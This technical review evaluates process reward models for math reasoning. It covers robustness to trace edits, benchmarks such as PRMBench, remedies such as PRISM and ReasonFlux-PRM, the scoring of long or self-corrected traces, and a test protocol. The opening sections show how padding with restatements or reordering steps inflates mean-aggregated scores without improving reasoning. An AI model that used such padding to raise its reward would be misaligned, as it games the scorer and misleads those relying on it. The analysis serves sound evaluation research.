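Other tests edit a trace without changing its reasoning, so any change in the score is suspect. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) applied three such edits to 4,687 solutions and scored them with five PRMs. One edit inserts restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", another swaps steps that do not depend on each other, and the third adds confident phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition". The team had a Llama model write the solutions and, in about half of them, plant an error in the middle and carry it through to a wrong answer.

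Altering traces can damage a reward model's scores in two ways. Score inflation means that altered solutions score higher than before. Lost correlation means that the scores are less closely related to whether solutions are correct. Either can occur alone. If every score rises by 0.1, scores are inflated but their correlation with correctness stays the same. If correct solutions lose 0.1 and equally many wrong ones gain 0.1, the average score stays the same but the correlation falls.

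Padding can inflate a score through arithmetic alone when the trace score is the mean of the step scores. Take five steps that average 0.7 and add five restatements that score 0.9 each:

    before:  (5 × 0.7) / 5            = 0.7
    after:   (5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.8

Adding m restatements to k steps changes the mean by m/(k + m) times the restatements' average score minus the original steps' average score. The mean rises whenever the restatements score higher on average than the original steps, which is easy to achieve because a restatement of something true is also true. A wrong solution padded to 0.8 would beat a correct one at 0.75. The minimum of the step scores cannot rise this way, and the product would fall from 0.17 to 0.10. The calculation assumes that the restatements don't change the original steps' scores, but they could, because a PRM uses them as context for every later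 step.

Shihab and colleagues used the mean for all five PRMs. The table gives each model's correlation with correctness on unaltered solutions, how much of that correlation disappeared, and the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

| PRM | Correlation before | Lost to restatements | Lost to reordering | Inflated by restatements | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
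| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6 | 21.5 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | -0.059 | -0.014 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Skywork-o1 | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8 | 15.1 |

Restatements inflated almost half of the Qwen PRM's scores, but they lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness more, even though its average score fell slightly. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores had little to do with correctness before the traces were altered. Confident phrases lowered no model's correlation by more than 0.02. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so the extra length of the restatements is probably not what hurt it. A Llama model that judged solutions directly, with no training as a PRM, started at a correlation of 0.340 and lost no more than 0.014 under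 any of the three changes.

The reordering results need more caution. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and found that 11.3 per cent of the reordered ones no longer made sense, compared with 3.6 per cent of the padded ones. Shihab and colleagues filtered out the invalid solutions, but the annotators saw only the sample, so the rest probably still includes some broken reorderings, which a PRM should score lower.

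Their explanation of the lost correlation is also incomplete. They model reordering as random noise, unrelated to correctness, that spreads out the scores. For such noise to lower Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.152 from 0.381, its variance would have to be 1.8 times that of the original scores. But in their plot, the scores of wrong solutions rise while those of correct solutions stay roughly the same. Noise unrelated to correctness would affect both groups alike. A shift that favours wrong solutions is worse than noise because averaging over many solutions does not remove it.

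### Changes that should lower the score

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested harmless and damaging changes side by side on solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o made the edits. They used the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step score for Skywork's, in line with what each model learned to predict. These are the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

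| Change | Qwen2.5-Math | Skywork-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | -0.01 | -0.02 |
| Made wordier | -0.01 | -0.03 |
| Reordered within a step | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | -0.85 | -0.45 |
| False assumption added | -0.78 | -0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | -0.32 | -0.20 |
| Question removed | -0.07 | -0.20 |

Both PRMs pass the test on harmless edits. This is consistent with the inflation that Shihab and colleagues found, because the edits make steps wordier without adding more of them, and the trace score is the minimum or last step score, so padding cannot raise an average. The results may slightly understate the effect of harmless edits, because people reviewed only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. The review could therefore remove pairs with large score changes but not those with small ones.

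Average score drops for the damaging edits obscure large differences between solutions. Many solutions with a false assumption lost their entire score from the Qwen PRM, while many others lost almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises a swapped question and that Qwen's largely misses it, but the average drop they report is larger for Qwen's.

Skywork's PRM changes its score only slightly when an edit adds a false assumption, which may be partly correct. In the paper's example, the edit inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and leaves the calculation unchanged. A detector of wrong steps should flag this, but Skywork's PRM estimates the probability of success, and an assumption that nothing later depends on hardly affects the answer.

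Larger benchmarks insert many kinds of error. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite correct PRM800K solutions so that they contained specified faults, such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular arguments. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. On a scale that combines performance on right and wrong steps, people scored 83.8 and the best of 25 models scored 68.8. The combined score does not show that some models erred in opposite directions. One RLHFlow PRM accepted 95.0 per cent of the correct steps but caught only 13.0 per cent of the wrong ones, while a Skywork PRM accepted 30.1 per cent and caught 79.7 per cent. About one step in six is wrong, so a model that approved every step would be 84 per cent accurate.

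Scores on PRMBench had almost no relation to success in best-of-8. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the seven PRMs compared all fell between 72.7 and 75.1 per cent, leaving little variation to correlate. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, whereas Shihab and colleagues treat restatements as harmless. A PRM that marks down every restatement does well on PRMBench but may look unstable on their test, so a developer has to decide first whether to mark down repetition.

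*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) reports that the Qwen PRM tends to flag errors later than they occur. This does little harm when ranking finished solutions, but a guided search will already have built on the mistake by then. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a step's score may reflect agreement with the final answer line rather than the step's contribution, and recommends testing with and without that line. An ordinary PRM scores earlier steps without access to the answer, so the warning applies mainly to last-step scores and to judges that read the whole trace.

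### High scores for plausible mistakes

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, study wrong steps that look right. On PRMBench, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4 per cent of correct steps but recognised only 30.7 per cent of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct, although only 14.2 per cent of the complete solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many good steps before its first mistake. When the text doesn't indicate whether a step is correct, the ordinary PRM loss is lowest if the network outputs the base rate, 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every such step as correct.

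Their remedy, PRISM, applies the preference loss to pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one correct and one wrong. PRM800K supplies about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, they use a later step from the same solution as the wrong choice. After "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies", for example, the correct step is "12 × 8 = 96" and the wrong one is "96 / 16 = 6", which is true but comes too early. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates well and moves on to those it separates less well.

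| Measure on PRMBench (per cent, except the last row) | Qwen PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps accepted | 69.3 | 47.1 |
| Correct steps rejected | 4.3 | 12.7 |
| PRMBench score | 65.5 | 68.0 |

Raising the threshold alone would also trade one error for the other, but PRISM had the better trade-off across thresholds, so it improved the ranking. The increase in wrongly rejected steps is still considerable. An average PRMBench solution has about 2 wrong steps and 11 correct ones, so PRISM catches roughly one more wrong step in every two solutions and wrongly rejects about two more correct steps.

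Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm. For a scorer that only accepts or rejects, best-of-N picks at random among the accepted solutions. If a share p of the samples is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed

    p / (p + (1 - p) α)

however many samples there are. Rejecting correct solutions only slows the search, provided that α is zero. If the scorer accepts some wrong solutions and also rejects a share β of the correct ones, the ceiling drops further, to p(1 - β) / (p(1 - β) + (1 - p) α). With p = 0.5, and the step error rates from the table standing in for error rates on whole solutions, the ceiling rises from 58 to 65 per cent, so the trade pays off here. Real PRMs give graded scores, which makes the formula an illustration and not a forecast.

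Label imbalance cannot be the whole cause. The pairs contain as many wrong steps as correct ones, yet training on the enlarged set with the ordinary loss reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing steps directly. The Qwen PRM was also trained on its own set of filtered labels, so the proportions in PRM800K are at best indirect evidence about that model.

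PRISM discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, although these mistakes most need fixing. Treating early steps as wrong may also penalise a policy that legitimately skips ahead. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, F1 after the third round of training rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. As a training reward, PRISM raised a small policy's GSM8K accuracy from 31.2 to 42.5 per cent, with much smaller changes elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues also report gains in guided search and best-of-N, although their MATH tests used only 100 problems.

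### A test protocol for a new scorer

The following checks take a few hundred problems and need no access to the scorer's weights.

1. Write down the target, the boundaries and the aggregation rule that the application will use, and keep them fixed. Collect correct and incorrect traces from the policy that the scorer will judge, since results for one policy may not carry over to another.
2. Score prefixes from several points in each trace. If the target is success probability, run at least eight rollouts from each prefix and compare. Check the order among prefixes of the same problem separately from the average overestimate. If the target is validity, compare with human step labels instead.
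3. Rephrase steps, insert restatements and swap independent steps, with neutral filler as a control. Have people check a random sample of every kind of edit, not just those that moved the score. Report both inflation and lost correlation.
4. Change a number in one step and carry the error through to the answer. In other copies, add a false assumption or swap the question. Report accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately, and record whether the score drops at the altered step or only later. Repeat with the final answer line removed.
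5. Score the same finished traces with some boundaries merged and others moved into the middle of a sentence. The text is identical, so large changes in the trace score come from the cuts.
6. Run the intended search or selection, and compare it with a single sample and with a majority vote. If the scorer gains only a point or two over these, differences between altered inputs will be too small to interpret.

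## Scoring the long traces of reasoning models

PRMs are often trained on solutions of around ten steps, but splitting a reasoning model's trace at blank lines can produce more than 150 segments. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound segments, and a program discards any trace with a rejected segment. If the errors are independent, a sound trace of n segments has probability 0.98^n of being kept. The program discards 18 per cent of sound traces with 10 segments and 87 per cent of those with 100. To discard only 18 per cent of the 100-segment traces, the PRM would need an error rate of 0.2 per cent.

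Real errors tend to cluster, because a PRM that misjudges a notation or a style will do so throughout a trace. Suppose it misreads one trace in ten, rejects a fifth of the sound segments there, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its average error rate is still 2 per cent, but the losses stop growing at a tenth of all sound traces:

| Sound segments in the trace | Discarded, independent errors (per cent) | Discarded, clustered errors (per cent) |
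|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 9 |
| 30 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 87 | 10 |

Using shorter segments does not necessarily increase the loss either. Cutting each of 100 segments in two leaves the loss at 87 per cent if the error rate per segment also halves. If the error rate stays at 2 per cent, the loss rises to 98 per cent, and it could rise further if short fragments are unlike the PRM's training data. The expected number of false rejections per trace therefore matters more than the number of segments.

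PRMs also accept wrong steps. In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, the Qwen PRM accepted 69.3 per cent of them. If a PRM accepts wrong segments at that rate and independently rejects 2 per cent of sound ones, then with 10 segments, 82 per cent of sound traces survive, compared with 58 per cent of traces containing one wrong segment. With 100 segments, the figures are 13 and 9 per cent. The program then discards most of the sound traces, and the share of sound traces among the survivors is no higher than with 10 segments.

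False rejections affect best-of-N less than a program with a fixed threshold, because best-of-N uses only the ranking and wrong traces collect false rejections too. They do harm when candidates differ in length, since a long sound trace has more chances than a short one to receive one low score.

### Four verifiers in 14 domains

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares ORMs and PRMs under matched conditions, each in a discriminative form, which outputs a number directly, and a generative form, which writes an analysis first.

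| Verifier | Training signal | Score for the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | one label per finished trace | the model's single output |
| Discriminative PRM | step labels up to the first error | lowest step score |
| Generative ORM | analyses whose verdict matches the trace label | average probability of "yes" |
| Generative PRM | analyses whose step verdicts match the labels | average probability of "yes" |

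The generative PRM stops checking at the first step it labels wrong. Both generative models produce 10 or 16 analyses per trace, and the score is the average over them.

In the mathematics experiments, all four models learned from the human labels of PRM800K. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM overall, both at judging ProcessBench solutions and at choosing the best of 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the discriminative ORM did worse than a majority vote. The generative models did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

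The other domains came from MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test that covers 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering. The verifiers were trained on about 84,000 traces for 5,750 questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given the correct answers, labeled the steps in these traces. On traces from five policies, the discriminative PRM lost its advantage over the discriminative ORM, and the generative PRM fell behind the other three verifiers. The generative ORM did best, without a notable loss in any domain, but it took roughly 100 times as long per trace as a discriminative model (0.057 seconds against 0.0005).

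Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to longer traces and noisier step labels. When they split the traces by number of steps, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs as length grew. They also correlated each verifier's gain over majority voting with the average number of steps in a domain. The correlation was -0.61 for the generative PRM, -0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be distinguishable from chance, so only the generative PRM's is good evidence. Domains with longer traces also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain that correlation.

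Seven of the eight length groups in this experiment cover traces of 13 steps or fewer, and the last covers everything from 14 to 162. The decline is therefore better established between three and a dozen steps than for traces with hundreds of steps.

Label noise is a separate problem. When some of the human step labels in PRM800K were flipped at random, the discriminative PRM deteriorated quickly while the generative one held up. The generative PRM had a different weakness because its training data was unintentionally filtered by length. An analysis enters the training set only if its verdict agrees with the label at every step up to the first error. If agreement is 95 per cent per step and independent, 77 per cent of analyses survive for a five-step trace but only 8 per cent for a 50-step one. The filter left 94,156 analyses for the generative PRM, compared with 171,780 for the generative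 ORM, and the surviving traces were shorter than those in the test. The generative PRM gained least in the domains with the largest length mismatch. However, relabelling with a stronger model and relaxing the filter barely reduced the mismatch and did not improve the results, so it remains untested whether the mismatch explains the smaller gains.

### What the length theorems assume

Lee and colleagues also prove that a PRM's error grows with length while an ORM's need not. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are, and û_t the PRM's estimate of it. The trace score is the product of the estimates, so its error on a logarithmic scale is a sum over T steps:

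    Δ = Σ_t (log û_t - log u_t)
    E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² - 2kρ) T

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the per-step errors. Errors can be related only between steps at most k apart, and ρ limits how much they can cancel. If errors don't cancel and σ is 0.05, the product is typically off by a factor of at least 1.17 after 10 steps and 1.65 after 100. For a generative PRM that uses a single analysis, random variation in the analysis adds to σ² and worsens the bound.

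The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions limit its use. The theorem for ORMs assumes that the variance of their error does not grow with trace length, but whether it grows is the main question. A model that reads a whole trace at once can overlook more in a longer one. The proof also assumes that a correct final step implies that all previous steps were correct. That rules out self-corrected traces, so the theorems cannot explain why PRMs do badly on them.

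Finally, the theorems are about the product of the step scores, but the experiments used the minimum. The minimum also falls as traces get longer, but slowly. If every step of a sound trace should score 0.9 and the noise in the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score averages about 0.75 over 10 steps and 0.65 over 100.

Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the minimum, mean, product and last value of the step scores, with the minimum slightly ahead. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports the same result on 23 sets of mathematics problems. In best-of-8 with the Qwen PRM, the four rules scored between 72.0 and 72.7 per cent, differences well within chance. The sum of the scores did much worse, at 67.6 per cent. The mean and the last value should escape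 much of the effect of accumulation across steps, so these comparisons suggest that the trouble lies more in the step scores than in the rule that combines them.

Step scores become less informative further from the answer. Cinquin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between the PRM's score and the correctness of the answer near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that decline would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the outcome is still open at the earlier point. But the decline matters for guided search whatever its cause. None of the search methods they tried beat best-of-8, although the methods generated considerably more tokens. The most accurate search method reached 71.9 per cent.

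### Traces that recover from an error

The first-error convention does not fit reasoning models, which often correct their own mistakes and continue correctly. Recent work, including that of Jia and colleagues, still uses it. Lee's PRMs were trained without labels for steps after the first error, so their scores for those steps in a corrected trace are extrapolations.

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues used the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite containing at least one wrong step. These solutions, which they call "aha" traces, make up 15.3 per cent of the benchmark, or about 520 of 3,400. Both kinds of PRM did much worse on them than the ORMs did. Moving from a 1.5-billion to a 7-billion-parameter base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned the first-error convention more thoroughly.

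This test doesn't show whether the ORMs recognise corrections. Every solution in the subset has a right answer, so a verifier that approved everything would get a perfect score. The subset's definition also includes solutions that reach the right answer by luck without correcting the error, and an auditor would want a PRM to reject those.

The result is more puzzling because, in the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues marked a training solution as correct only if all its steps were correct. The ORMs had therefore learned from labels that treat an "aha" trace as wrong. They may have accepted more of these traces because a single label per solution teaches a model less about small errors. But they were not simply approving everything, since their performance dropped sharply when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The drop was greater for larger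 models.

*Beyond the First Error* has a cleaner comparison, between solutions with no errors and solutions with an error that is later corrected. All of them end with the right answer.

| PRM | Error-free solutions accepted (per cent) | Self-corrected solutions accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-o1 | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd | 79 | 27 |

The Qwen PRM loses only 10 points, but this is probably more because it is lenient than because it recognizes corrections. In the same paper's test of individual steps in long traces, it accepted 97 per cent of correct steps, but only 63 per cent of the steps it accepted were correct. Math-Shepherd and Skywork were stricter and accepted less than 40 per cent of correct steps. A scorer that accepts most repaired traces is useful only if it also rejects traces whose errors remain.

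### Ordinary PRMs on reasoning models' traces

Existing scorers are poor at finding the errors that people mark in long reasoning traces. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 traces from three reasoning models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens. They were split at blank lines, and GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections that each covered one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per trace. People with postgraduate degrees then checked every section for errors, rather than stopping at the first error. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM found 30 per cent of the wrong sections, and 35 per cent of the sections it flagged were wrong. Its F1 was 29.2. The best model in the test, a general language model prompted to look for errors, had an F1 of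 only 40.8.

The PRM's result depends partly on the chosen threshold. He et al. flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. If the scores are normally distributed, this flags about 16 per cent of sections, regardless of how many are wrong. They had also selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so the threshold may have been too strict to catch many of these. A strict threshold is a weaker explanation for the PRM's low precision.

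In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same PRM can steer a reasoning model. They split traces into steps at blank lines. At each step, the policy wrote five candidates, the PRM scored them, and the policy continued from the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage accuracy for a single unguided attempt and for the guided search. The last three policies listed are reasoning models.

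| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH, 500 problems | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
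| gpt-oss-20b | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance raised the standard models' accuracy in every case, with relative gains of up to about 70 per cent, but lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases, with relative losses of up to 14 per cent. In the ninth case, which contradicts the paper's conclusion, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rose from 24 to 41.5 per cent on OlympiadBench. This was one of the largest gains in the table, and the guided accuracy exceeded the 32 per cent of problems that the model solved in at least one of four unguided attempts.

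Most of the losses are one to five points, and on 500 problems a difference of two points can easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this PRM fails to help reasoning models than that it harms them. The unguided scores are surprisingly low for reasoning models. In another study, a similar 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained further, solved about 90 per cent of the same MATH problems. If something in the set-up, such as a limit on length, lowered the policies' scores, it may have affected the guided runs differently.

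DeepSeekMath also went through reinforcement learning, yet it benefited from guidance. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty probably comes from the long thinking style rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The first-error convention may be one cause. After the incorrect step "12 × 8 = 86", one candidate next step might be "Then 86 / 16 = 5.375" and another "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96". A search needs the second to score higher, but a PRM trained under the convention has not learned which of the two is better.

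### Do formatting features drive the scores?

Dontsov and colleagues looked for the cause inside the PRM, which has 28 layers. They first trained linear probes, simple models that predict the final score from the internal state at a given layer. For each policy they used 12,000 reasoning steps and kept a sixth for testing. On standard models' text, probes at the early layers explained almost none of the variation in scores, and predictions improved only from the middle layers onwards. On reasoning models' text, probes explained more than 60 per cent of the variation from the second layer. They infer that the PRM scores reasoning traces by their surface properties, because early layers tend to represent such properties.

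However, a score that surface features predict can still be right. Long traces contain many segments such as "Okay, so I need the total number of cookies first", which a scorer can identify as harmless from surface features alone. If a trace mixes these with calculations, much of the variation in its scores could come from the type of segment, and a probe could detect that early. Showing that the shallow signal is misleading would require comparing the probe's predictions with human labels.

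The second analysis used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Each had 32,768 features, of which 60 could be active at a time. The team examined layer 15 and gave each feature a preference score:

    preference = a_r / (a_r + a_s)

where a_r is its average activity on reasoning models' text and a_s its average activity on standard models' text. They kept features that scored above 0.7 consistently across 72 pairs of datasets and confirmed them on 36 others. Fifty features qualified. By the researchers' reading of the text that activated them, 10 respond to mathematical content and 40 to formatting, such as white space, unusual characters and punctuation.

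The selection procedure cannot show that the PRM relies on style instead of mathematics, although the paper presents the result as direct evidence that it does. The procedure picks out features that distinguish two kinds of text with visibly different formats, so any language model that represents punctuation would yield many formatting features, whether or not its output depended on them. The preference score is calculated without using the PRM's reward. A more informative test would be to switch off the 40 features, or strip the unusual formatting from the traces, and see whether the scores become more accurate. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, rephrasing standard solutions barely changed this PRM's scores, although reasoning traces might give a different result.

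Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one PRM and three reasoning models, and that interpreting features is subjective. This PRM did fail in guided search, but the formatting explanation for that failure is still a hypothesis.

### ReasonFlux-PRM

If the mismatch between training and test text is the problem, training on long traces should help. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, using the output format of models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write a long, disorderly thinking trace before a short, tidy final response. They first tested whether existing PRMs can pick good thinking traces for training another model. For each PRM, they ranked 59,000 traces from a Gemini model by average step score, then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the top 1,000. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy after training, in per cent. GPQA-Diamond is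 a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| How the 1,000 traces were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen PRM (72B), from the thinking | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen PRM (72B), from the response | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| By people | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
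| ReasonFlux-PRM (7B) | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs score final responses better than thinking. Accuracy was higher with final responses, but only by one AIME problem, four MATH problems and three science questions. The larger Qwen PRM also did far better than random selection when it scored the thinking alone, so its scores of thinking are informative.

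ReasonFlux-PRM learns from step targets and a target for the whole trace. The step target combines three scores:

1. Alignment is the similarity in meaning between a thinking step and the corresponding step of the final response.
2. Quality is GPT-4o's judgment of whether the step is logically sound.
3. Coherence is high when a step is closer in meaning to the step before it than to steps from unrelated traces.

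A softmax gives the most weight to whichever of the three is highest. For the whole trace, GPT-4o summarises the solution strategy as a template, and a smaller model follows that template in five attempts at the problem. The target is the share of attempts that are correct. A strategy can therefore earn a high score even if the original trace contains errors in carrying it out.

These targets differ from every definition of a segment's score above, and combining them can reward a false step. Suppose "12 × 8 = 86" gets 0.9 for alignment, because the response contains the nearly identical "12 × 8 = 96", 0.5 for coherence, and 0.1 for quality. The weighted score is 0.60. With a quality score of 1.0, it would be 0.84, so the error lowers the score by less than a third. The alignment score also assumes that the thinking and the response have the same number of steps, which is seldom true when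 a long search is followed by a short write-up. During training, the scorer's input includes the final response, which does not exist while the policy is still thinking. The method is therefore better suited to scoring finished traces than to guiding search.

Zou and colleagues report average gains of 12.1 per cent when the scorer selects data for fine-tuning, 4.5 per cent when it supplies rewards for reinforcement learning and 6.3 per cent when it selects among up to 16 answers. The average gain over the human selection in the table is 4.7 points. The paper is unclear about the data behind these figures. The main text gives 10,000 training pairs for the scorer, but an appendix describes computing the targets for 1,000. The selection pool is the 59,000 Gemini traces in one passage and a set of 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces in another. If the data selected with ReasonFlux-PRM came from the second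 pool and the data selected with the other PRMs came from the first, better source material could account for part of ReasonFlux-PRM's lead.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, the reward combined a check of the final answer with a PRM's score. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the figures are averages over 16 runs.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
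|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 50.2 | 38.3 | 89.6 | 47.1 |
| With the Qwen PRM (7B) | 51.2 | 40.8 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| With ReasonFlux-PRM (7B) | 54.6 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 51.6 |

ReasonFlux-PRM did best, but the ordinary Qwen PRM also helped on all four tests. This limits the conclusion from Dontsov's experiment, since a PRM that cannot choose the next step for a reasoning model may still be useful for scoring whole traces alongside an answer check.

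### Labels for the steps after an error

*Beyond the First Error* keeps correctness as the target but changes the step boundaries and the labels. The researchers first replaced every line break in about 2,000 long traces with a space, then had a language model divide the text by meaning, so that each step held one distinct piece of reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these traces learned to write the separators itself. Its solutions to 500 MATH problems averaged 5,376 tokens but only 13.1 steps, or about 410 tokens per step. Splitting at blank lines, which Xiong and colleagues reported gives 30 tokens per segment, would divide a solution of that length into about 180 segments. If a program discarded a trace whenever it rejected a step, and wrongly rejected 2 per cent of sound steps independently, it would discard 23 per cent of sound traces divided by meaning and 97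 per cent of those divided at blank lines. Longer steps are harder to judge, though, so the true difference must be smaller.

OpenAI's o1 then labelled each step under two rules. Error propagation marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it. Error cessation marks a step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. Take the long version of the cookie solution, cut before "Then", "Wait" and "Alternatively":

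| Step | First-error convention | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem, ends with "12 × 8 = 86 cookies." | 0 | 0 |
| "Then 86 / 16 = 5.375." | 0 | 0 |
| "Wait", then the corrected product and answer | 0 | 1 |
| "Alternatively", then a second method and the answer | 0 | 1 |

Human reviewers agreed with 96.3 per cent of o1's labels, compared with 72.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8 per cent for GPT-4o, so the method depends on a strong judge. The team collected 1.7 million labels this way and trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters. The PRM's results on the 500 MATH problems are below, in per cent. The F1 is for steps from both MATH and AIME problems.

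| PRM | Best-of-64 | Guided search, 8 candidates per step | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 77.8 | 70.2 | 52.3 |
| Skywork-o1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 51.2 |
| New PRM | 81.6 | 75.0 | 82.8 |

In best-of-64 selection, the new PRM's lead over the average of its rivals grew with solution length, from 0.4 points on GSM8K, where solutions averaged 6.9 steps, to 8.0 points on AIME, where they averaged 25.8. The AIME figure is based on 30 problems, and the new PRM tied with Math-Shepherd at eight correct. In guided search, the new PRM beat Skywork's by only one point. A version trained on about a million labels reached 78.6 per cent by choosing the best of eight finished solutions, so even a PRM made for these traces was worse at guiding search than at ranking finished solutions.

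The team also labelled the same million steps with rollouts, which took about 23,040 GPU-hours on A100s. Best-of-64 accuracy was 76.0 per cent with the rollout labels and 78.6 per cent with o1's. Rollout labels deteriorate on long traces. When two different policies supplied the rollouts, their hard labels agreed on only 79 per cent of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

An ablation gives limited support to the paper's central idea. One PRM was trained on the same solutions, but only up to the first error. Another was also trained only up to the first error, but with extra solutions to make up the number of labels.

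| Training labels | MATH, best-of-8 | MATH, best-of-64 | AIME 2024, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4 | 78.0 | 20.0 |
| Up to the first error, extra solutions | 77.0 | 79.2 | 16.7 |
| All steps | 78.6 | 79.2 | 23.3 |

When trained on equal numbers of labels, the two methods tie on MATH in best-of-64 and differ by two problems on AIME. Labeling the steps after an error yields more training labels per solution, which saves money, but most of the advantage over older PRMs probably comes from training on long traces with accurate labels and sensible step boundaries.

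Step boundaries may matter less once a scorer has learned from such traces. In a further test on AIME, the PRMs chose among ten solutions per problem from a different reasoning model, at most two of them correct. The team split the same solutions into steps twice, once at reflection words and once at blank lines. The new PRM picked a correct solution for 53.3 per cent of problems with the first split and 50.0 per cent with the second, and no PRM's result changed by more than one problem out of 30. Few experiments vary only the step boundaries, as this one does, but the test is lenient because the team ranked solutions using only the score at the last step.

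A related remedy corrects rollout labels instead of replacing them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each successful rollout reached the answer by explicitly revising the step being scored. If it did, the rollout no longer counts as a success for that step. Suppose four of eight rollouts from "12 × 8 = 86" reach the correct answer, 6, all by redoing the multiplication. The soft label falls from 0.5 to 0, and the hard label from 1 to 0. This shifts the target from the probability of success towards the validity of the step, so the method is better suited to detecting errors than to choosing which attempt to continue.

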